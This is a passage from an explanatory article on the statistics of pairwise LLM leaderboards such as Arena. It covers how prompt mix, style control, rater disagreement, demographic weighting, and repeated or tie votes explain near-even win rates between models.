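A now leads by 56 Elo points. If the proportions are reversed, A wins 42% of comparisons and trails by 56 points. The even result therefore depends on the prompt mix as much as on the models. An unequal mix can also produce an even result. If A won 60% of coding comparisons and 20% of writing comparisons, each model would win 50% overall in a test with 75% coding prompts and 25% writing prompts.

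Someone who has the results for each category can redo this calculation with their own mix of work. Someone who can use both models could send code to A and writing to B, and would then get the preferred answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% from either model alone.

Arena's overall ratings reflect the mix of prompts its visitors write. On 22 November 2026, Arena's category for software and IT services held 3,086,586 votes, or 33% of all text votes, and creative writing held 16%. An advertising agency would have a very different mix of prompts.

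### Level overall, uneven in creative writing

On that date, Arena gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at their "Max" setting, the same overall rating, but ranked 5.2 first and 5.1 ninth in creative writing. The table shows the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the creative writing rating gap in this pair and two others.

| First model and second model | Overall ratings | Creative writing ratings | First model's win rate in creative writing |
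|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 and 1,502 | 1,525 and 1,492 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder | 1,512 and 1,512 | 1,504 and 1,488 | 52% |
| Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,512 and 1,502 | 1,488 and 1,525 | 45% |

In the last pair, the order reverses. Muse Wonder is 10 points ahead overall and 37 points behind in creative writing.

The two Fable models can be level overall even if 5.1 has no lead as large as its deficit in creative writing. Creative writing is about a sixth of the votes, so a lead of about 6 points on everything else offsets a 33-point deficit there. This calculation is rough because the ratings also depend on votes against other models.

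The 33-point gap could be partly chance. These leaderboard pages don't give confidence intervals, but Arena's creative writing table from March 2026 shows their typical width. A model with 5,602 votes had an interval of ±9 points, one with 1,144 votes had ±18, and one with 620 had ±24. If both Fable models had intervals of ±9, the gap between them would have a margin of about ±13, so its interval would clearly exclude zero. If both had ±24, the margin would be about ±34, and the gap could be chance. Searching a leaderboard for an unusually large category gap also tends to turn up gaps that chance has exaggerated.

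### How much rankings differ between categories

The public Arena votes are better for studying differences between prompts than between people. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data include each prompt's language and task category but not the voter's identity.

Jung and colleagues sorted their Arena votes into 400 narrow topics and then 53 broader categories. They ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

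None of the eight Claude models in the dataset ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used an LLM to explain these wins, and its explanation was Claude's precision with structured data. This is plausible, but the LLM generated it afterwards from the answers, not from reasons the voters gave.

MiniMax-M1 had the largest deviation of any model. It was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. A model that was average overall could therefore win half its comparisons with MiniMax-M1 and still be a much worse choice for maths.

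Some of the variation between rankings is sampling error. With 53 models and 53 categories, the dataset has an average of about 70 decisive votes per model in each category. The standard error of a win rate based on 70 votes is 6 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar win rates. The correlations between rankings would therefore be below 1 even if each model were equally good in every category.

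### Small categories and chance gaps

Suppose two models are exactly equal in all 53 categories, and a tester checks each one for a difference at the 5% level. On average, 2.65 categories will show a "significant" difference. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. A tester who reports only those categories could describe specialities that neither model has.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 53 tests, each category has to pass at the 0.094% level, so the observed difference must be at least 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses more real differences. A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those the tester reports.

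Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate in a category with its win rate everywhere else and reported the difference as a z-score, which is the difference in standard errors. If they tested all 53 models in all 53 categories, they made 2,809 comparisons, and about 140 would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the z-score threshold to about 4.3. MiniMax-M1's z-score in maths was above 8, which is very unlikely to be luck.

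The case is weaker for the narrower topics. MiniMax-M1 had a z-score of 5.43 for solving algebra questions and 4.16 for advanced number theory. Searching all 400 topics for all 53 models would involve 21,200 tests and a threshold of about 4.7, which only the algebra result passes. The number theory result is still believable because it fits the model's overall record in maths, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

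Partial pooling deals with the same problem by moving each category's win rate towards the overall rate, and moving it further when the category has few votes. Jung and colleagues used a version of this, the beta-binomial model, to rank models within categories. The method works as though each category began with some imaginary votes. If these are 25 wins and 25 losses, a model that wins 9 of 10 real votes gets an estimate of 34/60, or 57%, while one that wins 900 of 1,000 gets 925/1,050, or 88%.

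The number of imaginary votes should depend on how much the underlying win rates differ between categories. Fifty suits a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and fewer would suit a larger one. A model's real advantage in a small category will still look smaller than it is until more votes come in, so a small estimated advantage there is not evidence that the models are equal.

### Ratings for a single prompt

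Categories can also be too broad. A model might be good at writing database queries in SQL and poor at designing web pages, and a coding category would average the two. But narrower categories soon have too few votes for a stable ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the number needed at 3,000 to 5,000. SQL made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting that many SQL votes would take around a million votes in total.

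Arena has since passed nine million votes. If the same share concerned SQL, there would be about 55,000 SQL votes. Each vote compares two models, and the leaderboard now has 427, so each model would average only about 260 SQL votes. Based on the March intervals, a model's SQL rating would then be uncertain by about 37 points either way.

Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the ratings from the text of the prompt. They replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a strength for each of 130 AI models. They still used the Bradley-Terry formula, but with strengths that depend on the prompt.

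Training adjusts the predictor to assign the highest possible probability to the recorded Arena votes, of which there are up to 1.5 million. This also pools votes, because votes on one SQL prompt help predict results on similar prompts without anyone having to define an SQL category.

The researchers tested the method on 41,507 comparisons kept out of training. The usual leaderboard, with one rating per model, predicted these votes better than a coin toss, and the best prompt-specific predictor beat the leaderboard by several times that margin. Which model people prefer therefore depends heavily on the prompt. For example, the predictor rated OpenAI's o1-mini much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

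Those topic results are predictions, not vote counts, but Frick and colleagues also tested the method on new votes. They built routers that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted strength, and entered them on Arena in January 2025 as if they were ordinary models. The best router scored 1,389 and the best single model available to it scored 1,364, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for the router. When the researchers compared each system's score in its worst category, the router's lead was 51 points, or about 57%.

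All four versions of the router beat the best single model on new votes, which they should not have done if the predictor had learned only chance patterns in old votes. The size of the lead is less certain. The top score came from the second-smallest version, which did better than the researchers could explain, and choosing the best of four results tends to overstate the gain.

### Accurate answers and attractive ones

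Strengths can also offset each other within a single comparison. If A is usually more accurate and B usually has the better presentation, raters may be split on almost every prompt. Breaking the votes down by category won't reveal these strengths, because both are present in every category. The analyst has to measure separately how accuracy and presentation affect the vote.

Arena does this with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. Style control adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

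P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. For length, it starts from

(A's length − B's length)/(A's length + B's length)

so that the difference is relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared.

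The analysis estimates the models' strengths and the γ coefficients together from all the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths predict, the length coefficient is positive, and a model that usually writes long answers loses part of its rating.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points and would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

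These effects are large enough to produce an even result. If A would win 56% of comparisons between answers of the same style, but B's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, the two advantages cancel and each model wins half the time.

Style control separated several models that had shared a rank in August 2024:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
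| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The two models fell in the rankings for different reasons. Adjusting for length alone moved GPT-4o mini only from sixth to eighth, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to eleventh. Grok 2 mini fell to fifteenth with either adjustment.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to cover emoji and emotional tone. The leaderboard history that Arena released as a dataset included versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents.

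### Should style count?

Many users want good style. A reader may understand a clear list more quickly than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may explain something the shorter one omits. Removing the effect of style then leaves part of what makes the answer useful out of the comparison. LMSYS acknowledges that which features count as distortions is partly a matter of interpretation.

A second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed that style shouldn't count. Style control uses votes on answers as the models wrote them, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that come with it. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Style control might then attribute to length some votes that the answer won by being correct. Arena warns of a similar problem with tone, since positive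 answers may also be better ones. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects directly.

The adjusted rating is probably more useful to a developer who can control the format, because it's easy to instruct a model to write short answers with few headings, but no instruction will reliably make an inaccurate model accurate. The unadjusted rating is closer to what someone will experience if they use the model as it comes. Neither rating measures accuracy directly. Raters can prefer a wrong answer for reasons other than length or formatting, and style control doesn't correct for those reasons.

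### Frequent small wins and rare large losses

So far, every win has counted the same. But A might be slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons on four fifths of the prompts and 10% on the rest:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in strength between two models is the logarithm of the odds of winning. On the first group of prompts, A's log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. On the second, they are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197. The average is

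0.8 × 0.405 + 0.2 × (−2.197) ≈ −0.12

so B is ahead by about 20 Elo points on average, even though the votes are even. Win rates understate large gaps because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% takes a gap of 70 Elo points, while moving from 90% to 100% would take an infinite one.

The two measures can favour different models. If A won 62% on the larger group instead of 60%, its overall win rate would be 51.6%, but its average log-odds would still be about −0.05, so B would have the higher average strength.

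Whether average strength is the better measure depends on what the log-odds represent. They show how consistently raters choose one answer, which may not match how much they care. For example, nearly everyone might pick an answer without a typo, giving it very high log-odds, even though few would mind getting the version with the typo. A subtle legal mistake could matter a great deal but produce log-odds near zero because most raters miss it.

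### How many repeated votes would reveal average strength

Even if log-odds measure strength of preference, ordinary votes aren't enough to calculate their average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem. It treats each combination of a user and a task as a separate context with its own utility gap, which is the difference in the value the user gets from the two models. Within a context, votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The aim is to rank the models by average utility across all contexts.

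With one vote per prompt, collecting more votes only makes the estimate of the average win rate more precise. In the example above, A wins 60% of the time on most prompts and 10% on the rest, for an average of 50%. The average would also be 50% if A won 40% of the time on most prompts and 90% on the rest. B is stronger on average in the first case and A in the second, so one vote per prompt can't show which model is stronger on average, no matter how many prompts are used.

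A second vote in each context doesn't separate these two cases either, because in each case A wins both votes in 29% of contexts and so does B. A third vote does separate them. In the original example, A wins all three votes in 17.3% of contexts and B wins all three in 19.7%. In the mirror image, these figures are swapped.

Aiyer and Shao's better methods use this kind of information. If p is A's chance of winning in a context, its log-odds equal an infinite sum:

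ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The term with power k compares A's chance of winning k votes in a row with B's. A tester who collects d votes per context can estimate only the first d terms, and leaving out the rest causes a systematic error. In the example, the true value is about −0.115, but the average estimate is −0.008 with three votes per context and −0.079 with ten.

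This error shrinks exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per context grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The obvious method, which estimates the utility gap in each context separately and averages the results, needs repeats in proportion to at least 1/Δ², so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

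The proof gives a growth rate rather than a universal number of repeats, because the number needed also depends on how one-sided individual contexts can be. If every context's win rate is between 10% and 90%, Aiyer and Shao's error bound falls below the gap in the example at 20 repeats. The test would still need many contexts.

One of their methods lowers the average number of votes per context by choosing that number at random. Most contexts get only one or two votes, and the few that get many are weighted more heavily. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the method averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per context. The tester must still be able to collect many votes on a single context when a large number is drawn.

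Aiyer and Shao also ran simulations based on public Arena data. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, estimated five models' strengths in each, and changed the mix of groups without changing any model's average utility. The obvious method needed far more repeats on the hardest mixes, while the other methods were largely unaffected.

Collecting such data from people would be harder than simulating it. The theory requires each repeat to be independent, but someone who sees the same two answers again may remember their first choice. It also assumes that everyone votes with the same amount of randomness. A careful person will choose more consistently than a careless one, and the method will treat that consistency as a stronger preference. Arena's existing votes can't supply the repeats, because its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or fewer than three each, normally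 on different prompts.

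## When groups of raters want different things

Opposing preferences can cancel across people as well as across prompts. For example, two populations of 1,000 raters might compare models A and B. In the first, every rater prefers A's answer half the time, and nothing about the person or the prompt predicts when. In the second, 500 raters always prefer A and 500 always prefer B. If each rater votes once, both populations produce about 500 votes for each model.

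The difference matters to a company deciding which model to offer. If it gives everyone in the divided population model A, 500 people get the answer they like less every time. Switching everyone to B does the same to the other 500, but letting people choose their own model gives all 1,000 the answers they prefer. In the torn population, choosing doesn't help, because each person would get their preferred answer half the time with either model, so the company might as well offer the cheaper one.

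Real populations probably fall somewhere in between. If p(r) is the share of comparisons in which rater r prefers A, and each person uses the model they prefer more often, the share of comparisons in which people get their preferred answer is

1/2 + the average of |p(r) − 1/2|

A 50% result can come from a torn population, where every rater prefers A half the time, or a divided one, where half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. If each rater were given the model they prefer more often, they would prefer its response 50% of the time in the torn population and 100% of the time in the divided one. If half the raters prefer A 70% of the time and the other half prefer it 30% of the time, the figure is 70%. A test with one vote per rater can estimate the average of p(r), the probability that rater r prefers A, but not how much p(r) varies between raters. Measuring that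 variation takes repeated votes from the same people.

### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

Testers often look for divisions by comparing demographic groups. For the HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety.

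The study recruited from 22 demographic groups. The US and the UK each had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and the US had three political groups while the UK had five. A Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 belongs to three of these groups, so raw win rates would mix the effects of age, ethnicity and politics.

To separate them, Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. It gives each AI model a baseline strength, θ, and an adjustment for each demographic group. For a particular rater, A's advantage over B is

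η = θA − θB + (uA − uB)/√3

where uA is the sum of A's adjustments for that rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Davidson's tie formula then gives the chances of a win, a tie and a loss, with η in place of d/2. "Hierarchical" means that the analysis uses partial pooling, which here pulls poorly supported adjustments towards zero. The adjustments simply add up, so this model can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Republicans.

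Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But rankings differed between groups, especially age groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

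Gemini ranked first among older people in both countries, but younger Americans ranked Magistral above it. A test with the right mix of ages would therefore find the two models even, although neither age group ranks them equally.

Rank shifts can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in strength could move one of them several places. Each demographic group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, and a win rate based on 150 votes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and the larger shifts by age are probably real.

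The authors work at Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to participants, and they recruited their raters through its platform. Prolific stands to gain if AI developers decide they need demographically balanced raters. The company has released the dataset, so other researchers can check the results.

### Opposite majorities in Arena votes

*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often two groups prefer opposite models, which HUMAINE's rank shifts don't show. It uses 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models. The public votes include no demographic information, so the paper groups them by the language of the prompt: English, Polish, Russian or Chinese.

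For each pair of models, they calculated a reversal rate. The published figures match the chance that two votes drawn at random come from language groups whose majorities prefer opposite models. These are the five most divided pairs, with the number of votes from each language:

| Models | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) | 46.7% |
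| Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
| o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

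The rate depends on the size of the two camps, not on how strongly they disagree. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, 32 of the 86 votes come from languages that preferred Gemini and 54 from English, so the rate is 2 × (32/86) × (54/86), or 47%. It would be the same whether Polish users preferred Gemini by 17 votes to 0 or by 9 to 8. The rate is highest, at 50%, when the camps are equally large.

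Many of these majorities could also be due to chance. If two models are evenly matched in all four languages, the three smaller groups will all favor the opposite model from the English group about one time in eight. Khalaf and colleagues searched 253 pairs, and four of their top five show this pattern. Chance would produce about four such pairs if only 32 of them were evenly matched.

The paper has better evidence that some of the differences are real. Choosing a mix of models to do well in every language, rather than on the combined votes, raised the win rate in the worst-served languages when the researchers tested it on votes they had held back. But a difference between languages isn't necessarily a difference in taste. Polish users may prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash because it writes better Polish. In that case, the raters want the same thing, and the two models are strong in different languages.

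*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* makes a stronger claim about language groups and reports that 72% of decisive Arena votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. Votes can cancel at that rate even if every rater has the same tendencies. If the stronger model in a pair wins 64% of the votes, the 36% it loses cancel 36% that it wins, for a total of 72%.

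The researchers also calculated separate ratings for each language and found much larger gaps between models than in the overall ranking. But some groups had as few as 50 votes to rate up to 52 models. With about two votes per model, a model can get an extreme rating by winning both. The researchers tested each group's ranking on the votes they had used to calculate it, which makes the ranking look more accurate than it would be on new votes.

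### What raters disagree about

Disagreement between raters is easier to see in datasets where several people judge the same two answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two of these datasets, MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. After leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found disagreement on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the disagreements and labelled the causes.

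| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

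The shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. They are also rough, because the researchers developed the categories on 100 examples from each dataset and checked their labels on 50 more. With samples that small, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. The causes are plausible, but the researchers assigned them after the fact. Mistakes alone can also produce a lot of disagreement. If all four raters share a preference and each independently has a 10% chance of picking the wrong answer, about 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴) will have at least one vote on each side.

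Strong disagreements are harder to attribute to slips. On 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Some of these disagreements may not reflect lasting differences in taste, because raters may have interpreted an ambiguous request differently. That should happen less often on Arena, where voters write their own prompts.

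LLM judges can hide this kind of division. On MultiPref, a judge using Arena-Hard's instructions named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. An LLM judge could therefore give a lopsided score to two models that divide people evenly over refusals.

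### Tastes that cut across demographic groups

Comparing demographic groups can miss these disagreements, because a preference for short answers or a dislike of refusals may not depend on age or politics. Suppose A writes short answers and B writes long ones, and half the people in every age group always want short answers. Each age group splits 50–50, so comparing them shows no difference, even though everyone has a firm preference. If instead 60% of younger people and 40% of older people want short answers, the comparison detects a difference, but age accounts for only 0.1²/0.5², or 4%, of the variation in people's preferences.

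Some evidence suggests that raters' demographics and familiarity with LLMs are poor guides to what tone they like. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer answers that sound less human. It tested for differences between groups using *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which links ratings of 21 models to information about the raters, who were born in 75 countries. It found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with LLMs, though this doesn't prove that the groups have the same tastes.

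Another approach is to rank the models separately for each person, as Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did in *Personalized Benchmarking* for 115 people who had each cast at least 25 votes in an older Arena dataset. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with the Elo method. With the Bradley-Terry model, it was 0.04, which they took as evidence that people's preferences differ greatly.

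Both figures come from the same votes, so the difference between them is due to the method, not taste. These people submitted an average of 59 different prompts. With 20 models to rank, that is about six votes per model, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the personal rankings would differ widely even if everyone had the same preferences.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) instead estimates how much tastes vary across 115,396 Arena votes, without ranking models for each person. If everyone felt the same about emoji, a more accurate answer would have a similar advantage whether or not it contained them. If some people love emoji and others hate them, votes are harder to predict when only one answer has them. The researchers used patterns like this to estimate the spread of tastes. They assumed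 that tastes for features of style follow a bell curve.

Their estimates for emoji show how a near-even result can include strong preferences. An answer with emoji would beat an otherwise identical one about 52% of the time. Someone whose liking for emoji is one standard deviation above average would choose the version with emoji about 75% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below average would choose it about 29% of the time. 46% of users dislike emoji, and 42% prefer an answer without a table.

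Only 9% prefer shorter answers, but two people who usually like detail can still disagree about whether a particular answer is too long. The 9% figure is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that length is the most common cause of disagreement.

Fradkin and colleagues also simulated users choosing among ten models from 2024 and 2025. For 53% of these users, the best model differed from the one that was best for the average user. But giving each user their own best model beat giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro only 55% of the time. People may disagree about which model is best while having only mild preferences, so these users are much closer to the torn population than to the divided one.

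Telling Gemini each person's preferences worked better, and the resulting answers had a predicted win rate of 68% over its ordinary ones. A company whose users disagree about emoji may therefore need a settings page rather than a second model. Disagreements about refusals are probably harder to settle with a setting, since a developer may not let users turn refusals off.

Fradkin and colleagues predicted these results from the estimated tastes and collected no new votes. They assumed that each person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, but acknowledge that their analysis can't separate lasting differences between people from tastes that change from vote to vote. If much of the variation is temporary, personalisation would help less than the simulation suggests.

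### How recruitment and weighting change the result

When groups have opposite preferences, an even result depends on how many people the tester recruits from each. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer A and 60% of older people prefer B. A test with 500 people from each group gives an even result. But if only 30% of the people who will use the models are under 35, A's win rate among them is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

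and B leads by 28 Elo points. If 70% are under 35, A leads by the same amount.

The tester can correct for this by weighting each vote by its group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the sample. If 30% of the population is under 35 and half the sample is, each younger person's vote counts as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and each older person's as 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, which gives 46% for A. HUMAINE similarly used US and UK census data to weight the demographic adjustments to its ratings.

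Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few votes can end up counting for a lot. The number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision is

n_eff = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the 1,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 862 unweighted ones. If the tester had recruited 900 younger people and 100 older ones, each older person's vote would count as 7 votes, and the 1,000 votes would be only about as precise as 200 unweighted ones. The 95% interval would widen from about ±3 percentage points to ±7. It is better to recruit enough people from each group from the start.

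Weights also correct only for characteristics that the tester has recorded. Suppose half the population prefers short answers, but the test's website attracts more people who do, so they make up 60% of its visitors in every age group. If A writes the shorter answers and everyone votes by length, A wins 60% of the votes. Weighting by age leaves that result unchanged, even though the population is evenly split.

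The people a tester recruits can also affect who benefits from the choice of model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* simulated groups of different sizes and backgrounds choosing one model for everyone. Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that people rated poorly. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others, so many people would prefer a different model whichever one was chosen.

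The right target population depends on the decision. Census weights suit a question about the general public, but a company should weight the votes to match its own customers. It also has to decide whether each person or each request should count equally. If ten heavy users each cast 50 votes for A and 500 other people each cast one vote for B, the vote is tied at 500 to 500, but 98% of the people prefer B.

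## Which extra votes separate the explanations

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced-choice votes can't show whether an even result comes from noise, a lasting split between raters, or indifference. Asking the same people again and letting them declare a tie can separate these explanations.

### What forced choices leave out

The theorem concerns one prompt with one fixed answer from each model. Each time a rater r compares the answers, they prefer A's, prefer B's or have no preference. Let m(r) be the chance that they prefer A's answer minus the chance that they prefer B's. Three quantities then describe the raters as a group:

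- The average preference, μ, is the average of m(r) across raters.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m(r) between raters.
- Indifference, α, is the average chance that a rater has no preference.

The theorem assumes that raters with no preference, when they have to choose, pick either answer with equal probability. A then wins a vote with probability (1 + μ)/2, which makes μ twice the preference margin δ. In an even result μ is 0, but τ and α can still differ widely:

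| Raters | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forced votes can't separate these cases because each vote has only two outcomes, so the probability that A wins describes it completely. If every vote comes from a new anonymous rater, the votes are independent and all have that same probability, which doesn't depend on τ or α. Any given sequence of votes is therefore equally likely to come from either of two groups with the same μ. A statistical test that correctly reports a lasting split 90% of the time would also report one 90% of the time when the votes were pure noise.

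Real groups are probably mixtures of the three cases. To see which mixtures are possible, score a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The square of the score is always 1, and it divides into four parts:

1 = μ² + τ + α + noise

Here noise is the variation in each rater's preference from one occasion to the next. When μ is 0, persistent disagreement, indifference and noise can have any shares that add up to 1.

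A clear win leaves almost as many possibilities open as a 50% result. If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4 and μ² is 0.16, so τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. Indifference could be anything up to 0.6, because A's lead of 40 percentage points has to come from raters with a preference.

### Asking the same rater twice

If each vote is scored +1 or −1, the product of two votes is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If a share D of pairs disagree, the average product is 1 − 2D.

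For votes by two different raters on the same answers, the average product is μ × μ, because the votes are independent. The share that disagree is therefore

D(two raters) = (1 − μ²)/2

When one rater votes twice, both votes have the same average, m(r), so their product averages m(r)². The average of m(r)² across raters is μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. This gives

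D(one rater twice) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting how often one rater disagrees with themselves from how often two raters disagree with each other leaves τ/2, so persistent disagreement (τ) is twice that difference.

In an even result, two raters disagree 50% of the time. If raters also change their own votes 50% of the time, τ is 0 and there is no lasting split. If they never change their votes, τ is 1. If they change 20% of them, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.6.

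### Offering a tie

Repeated votes can't separate noise from indifference, because raters with a fleeting preference and raters with none both change their vote half the time. A tie option can separate them. The share of ties estimates α, and A's share of all votes minus B's share estimates μ. But a tie option alone can't separate noise from a lasting split, because neither produces ties.

| Raters | Forced votes for A | One rater's votes that change | Ties, when allowed |
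|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A tester therefore needs both kinds of extra vote to recover all three quantities. The simplest way to get them is to show the same rater the same answers twice, with a tie button both times. Saravanan and colleagues show that this method also reveals whether some raters consistently declare more ties than others, and whether those raters tend to favour one model when they do choose.

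A tie button also removes the need to assume that raters with no preference split evenly. Suppose 26% of raters prefer A, 34% prefer B and 40% have no preference, but those with no preference choose A 60% of the time when they have to pick. Without the button, A gets 26% + 24% = 50%. With it, B would lead 34% to 26%.

Arena's votes are enough to estimate the average preference and the tie rate, but not persistent disagreement, because the same answers rarely get a second vote.

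Saravanan and colleagues tested the method on 360 simulated comparisons. A third had mostly noise, a third had substantial persistent disagreement (τ = 0.35) and a third had substantial indifference (α = 0.35). All three groups had the same set of win rates. A rule that used only the 512 forced votes on each comparison did no better than chance at sorting the comparisons into these groups. Repeated votes separated persistent disagreement from the other two groups but did not separate noise from indifference. Tie votes separated indifference from the other two but did not separate noise from disagreement. Using both kinds of vote sorted the comparisons reliably. The simulated raters followed the theorem's assumptions exactly, so this confirms that the mathematics works but not that real raters behave this way.

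### A design that also separates prompts

A model comparison normally covers many prompts, so an even result could also occur because each model is better on some of them. The same calculation can separate this explanation from differences between raters.

Suppose a test has 500 prompts, each with one fixed answer from each model. Two people judge each pair of answers, and one of them judges it again later, for a total of 1,500 votes. There is no tie button yet. A wins half the votes, and the tester compares votes in three ways:

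| Votes compared | Disagree (D) | Average product (1 − 2D) |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, different raters | 50% | 0 |
| Same prompt, different raters | 38% | 0.24 |
| Same prompt, same rater | 20% | 0.60 |

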